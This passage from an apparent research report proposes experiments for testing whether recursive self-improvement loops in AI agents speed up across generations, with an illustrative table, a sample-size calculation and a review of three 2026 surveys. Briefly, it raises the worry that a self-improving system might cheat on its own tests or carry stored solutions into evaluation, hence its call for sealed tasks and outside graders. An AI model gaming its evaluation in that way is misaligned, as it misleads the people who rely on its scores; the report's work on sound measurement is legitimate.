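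The most useful experiment would extend the swap test to every generation. Researchers would run a closed loop for four rounds and save a frozen copy of each improver. They would then give all five improvers, including the original, the same starting agent, base model and budget, and compare their gains per dollar over many runs.

The details matter:

- The budget should be in dollars instead of a number of proposals. Researchers should report the cost of creating each improver separately.
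- The final grades should come from held-out tasks, with a grader that had no part in the original loop.
- The improvers should keep their general lessons but lose any stored solutions. Chen and colleagues rejected one comparison because the later system had inherited parts of solutions that it could use on the new tasks.
- Some runs should also remove the general lessons, a control that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes. This would show how much of an improver's advantage comes from its memory and how much from its code.

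If all five improvers did equally well, even the weakest claim would fail for this loop. If the four later improvers all beat the original by the same amount, the first round produced a better improver but the other rounds added nothing. If each improver beat the one before, every round produced a better improver.

Even that wouldn't prove acceleration, because giving every improver the same starting agent leaves out the growing difficulty of the task. To measure it, researchers could try every improver on the agent from every generation. With three generations, the results might look like these made-up gains, in points per $1,000:

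| | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improver 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Improver 1 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Improver 2 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

Each improver gains 20% more than the last when both work on the same agent, but each new agent yields 30% less than the last to the same improver. In the actual loop, improver 0 works on agent 0, improver 1 on agent 1 and improver 2 on agent 2, so the gains fall from 10 to 8.4 to 7.1. Progress slows even though every improver is better than the one before. The loop would accelerate only if each improver were more than 43% better than the last.

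### How many runs it would take

The size of the experiment depends on how much luck affects each run. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is an assumption, and researchers want to detect a difference of 0.01 between two improvers. That is about as much as one accepted rewrite added in AIDE². A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed for each improver is then

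n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² = 2 · 7.85 · 0.02² / 0.01² ≈ 63

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the standard.

Comparing two improvers would therefore take 126 runs, and comparing five would take 315. With three runs per improver, as in the ignition test, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more. The main run of AIDE² raised the grade by 0.075, so if the assumption is roughly right, the ignition test could have reliably detected only an advantage nearly as large as that gain.

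An advantage that keeps building up would be much easier to detect. If each of the five improvers were 0.01 better than the last, the fifth would be 0.04 ahead of the first, and about four runs with each would usually be enough to detect the trend, so a pilot of 20 runs would be worth doing first. The full 315 runs, 63 with each improver, would be needed to tell neighboring generations apart or to make a tie convincing. A tie would then make an advantage of more than about 0.007 unlikely.

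At the pace of AIDE²'s main run, 315 runs of 50 steps, done one after another, would take about three and a half years. Other loops are much cheaper. Running 315 searches would cost roughly $2,500 with ELITE and roughly $9,500 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, plus the cost of the final tests. The result might be different for a research agent like AIDE², but it would still be the first good measurement of whether improvers keep getting better over several generations.

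### What three surveys require, and what they conclude

Three surveys from 2026 set out criteria for recursive self-improvement. The July survey, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the audit), focuses on who decides what counts as better. They call self-improvement bounded if a fixed outside evaluator judges it, and open-ended if the system can also change the criteria or the improvement process without any fixed outside standard. They recommend tracking whether AI systems become reliable judges of open-ended research, rather than benchmark scores.

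Philipp Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a similar criterion, that each round must use a harder test that the system still can't cheat on.

These criteria help determine how independent a system has become, but they don't measure acceleration. A system could write harder tests for itself every round and still improve more and more slowly, while a system with a fixed test could accelerate until it approached the highest possible score. Better tests would matter at that point because the system's score on the fixed test could hardly rise any further.

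The September survey by Wu and colleagues comes closer to addressing the question. It has separate criteria for performing better on tasks, retaining what was learned, and improving the procedure that produces updates. According to the audit, its test protocol includes sealed tasks, repeated runs, a control with a frozen improver, and a comparison of earlier and later improvers from the same starting points with equal resources.

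Liu and colleagues require much the same comparison in their November survey. To assess acceleration, they would also measure how long each generation takes, what resources it needs and whether the gains carry over to other fields. These measures make theirs the most useful of the three sets of criteria, because a loop can produce better improvers without producing them faster.

In their work on robot agents, Yang and Xu set a stricter rule that every updated improver has to beat its predecessor across tasks. Liu and colleagues accept that a useful line of agents may get worse in some generations. Their approach seems more sensible for judging a long run, since a loop could still accelerate overall despite one bad round.

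None of the surveys concludes that anyone has shown sustained acceleration. In July, Chen and colleagues judged that the need for outside feedback, limited computing power and the tendency of some loops to degrade still held back open-ended self-improvement. In September, Wu and colleagues found no reliable acceleration. In November, Liu and colleagues, who had access to the results from MetaRSI and AIDE², still concluded that better improvers over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

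These judgments are based at least as much on missing experiments as on negative results. Of the 90 studies in the audit that described their systems as recursive self-improvement, only 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently.
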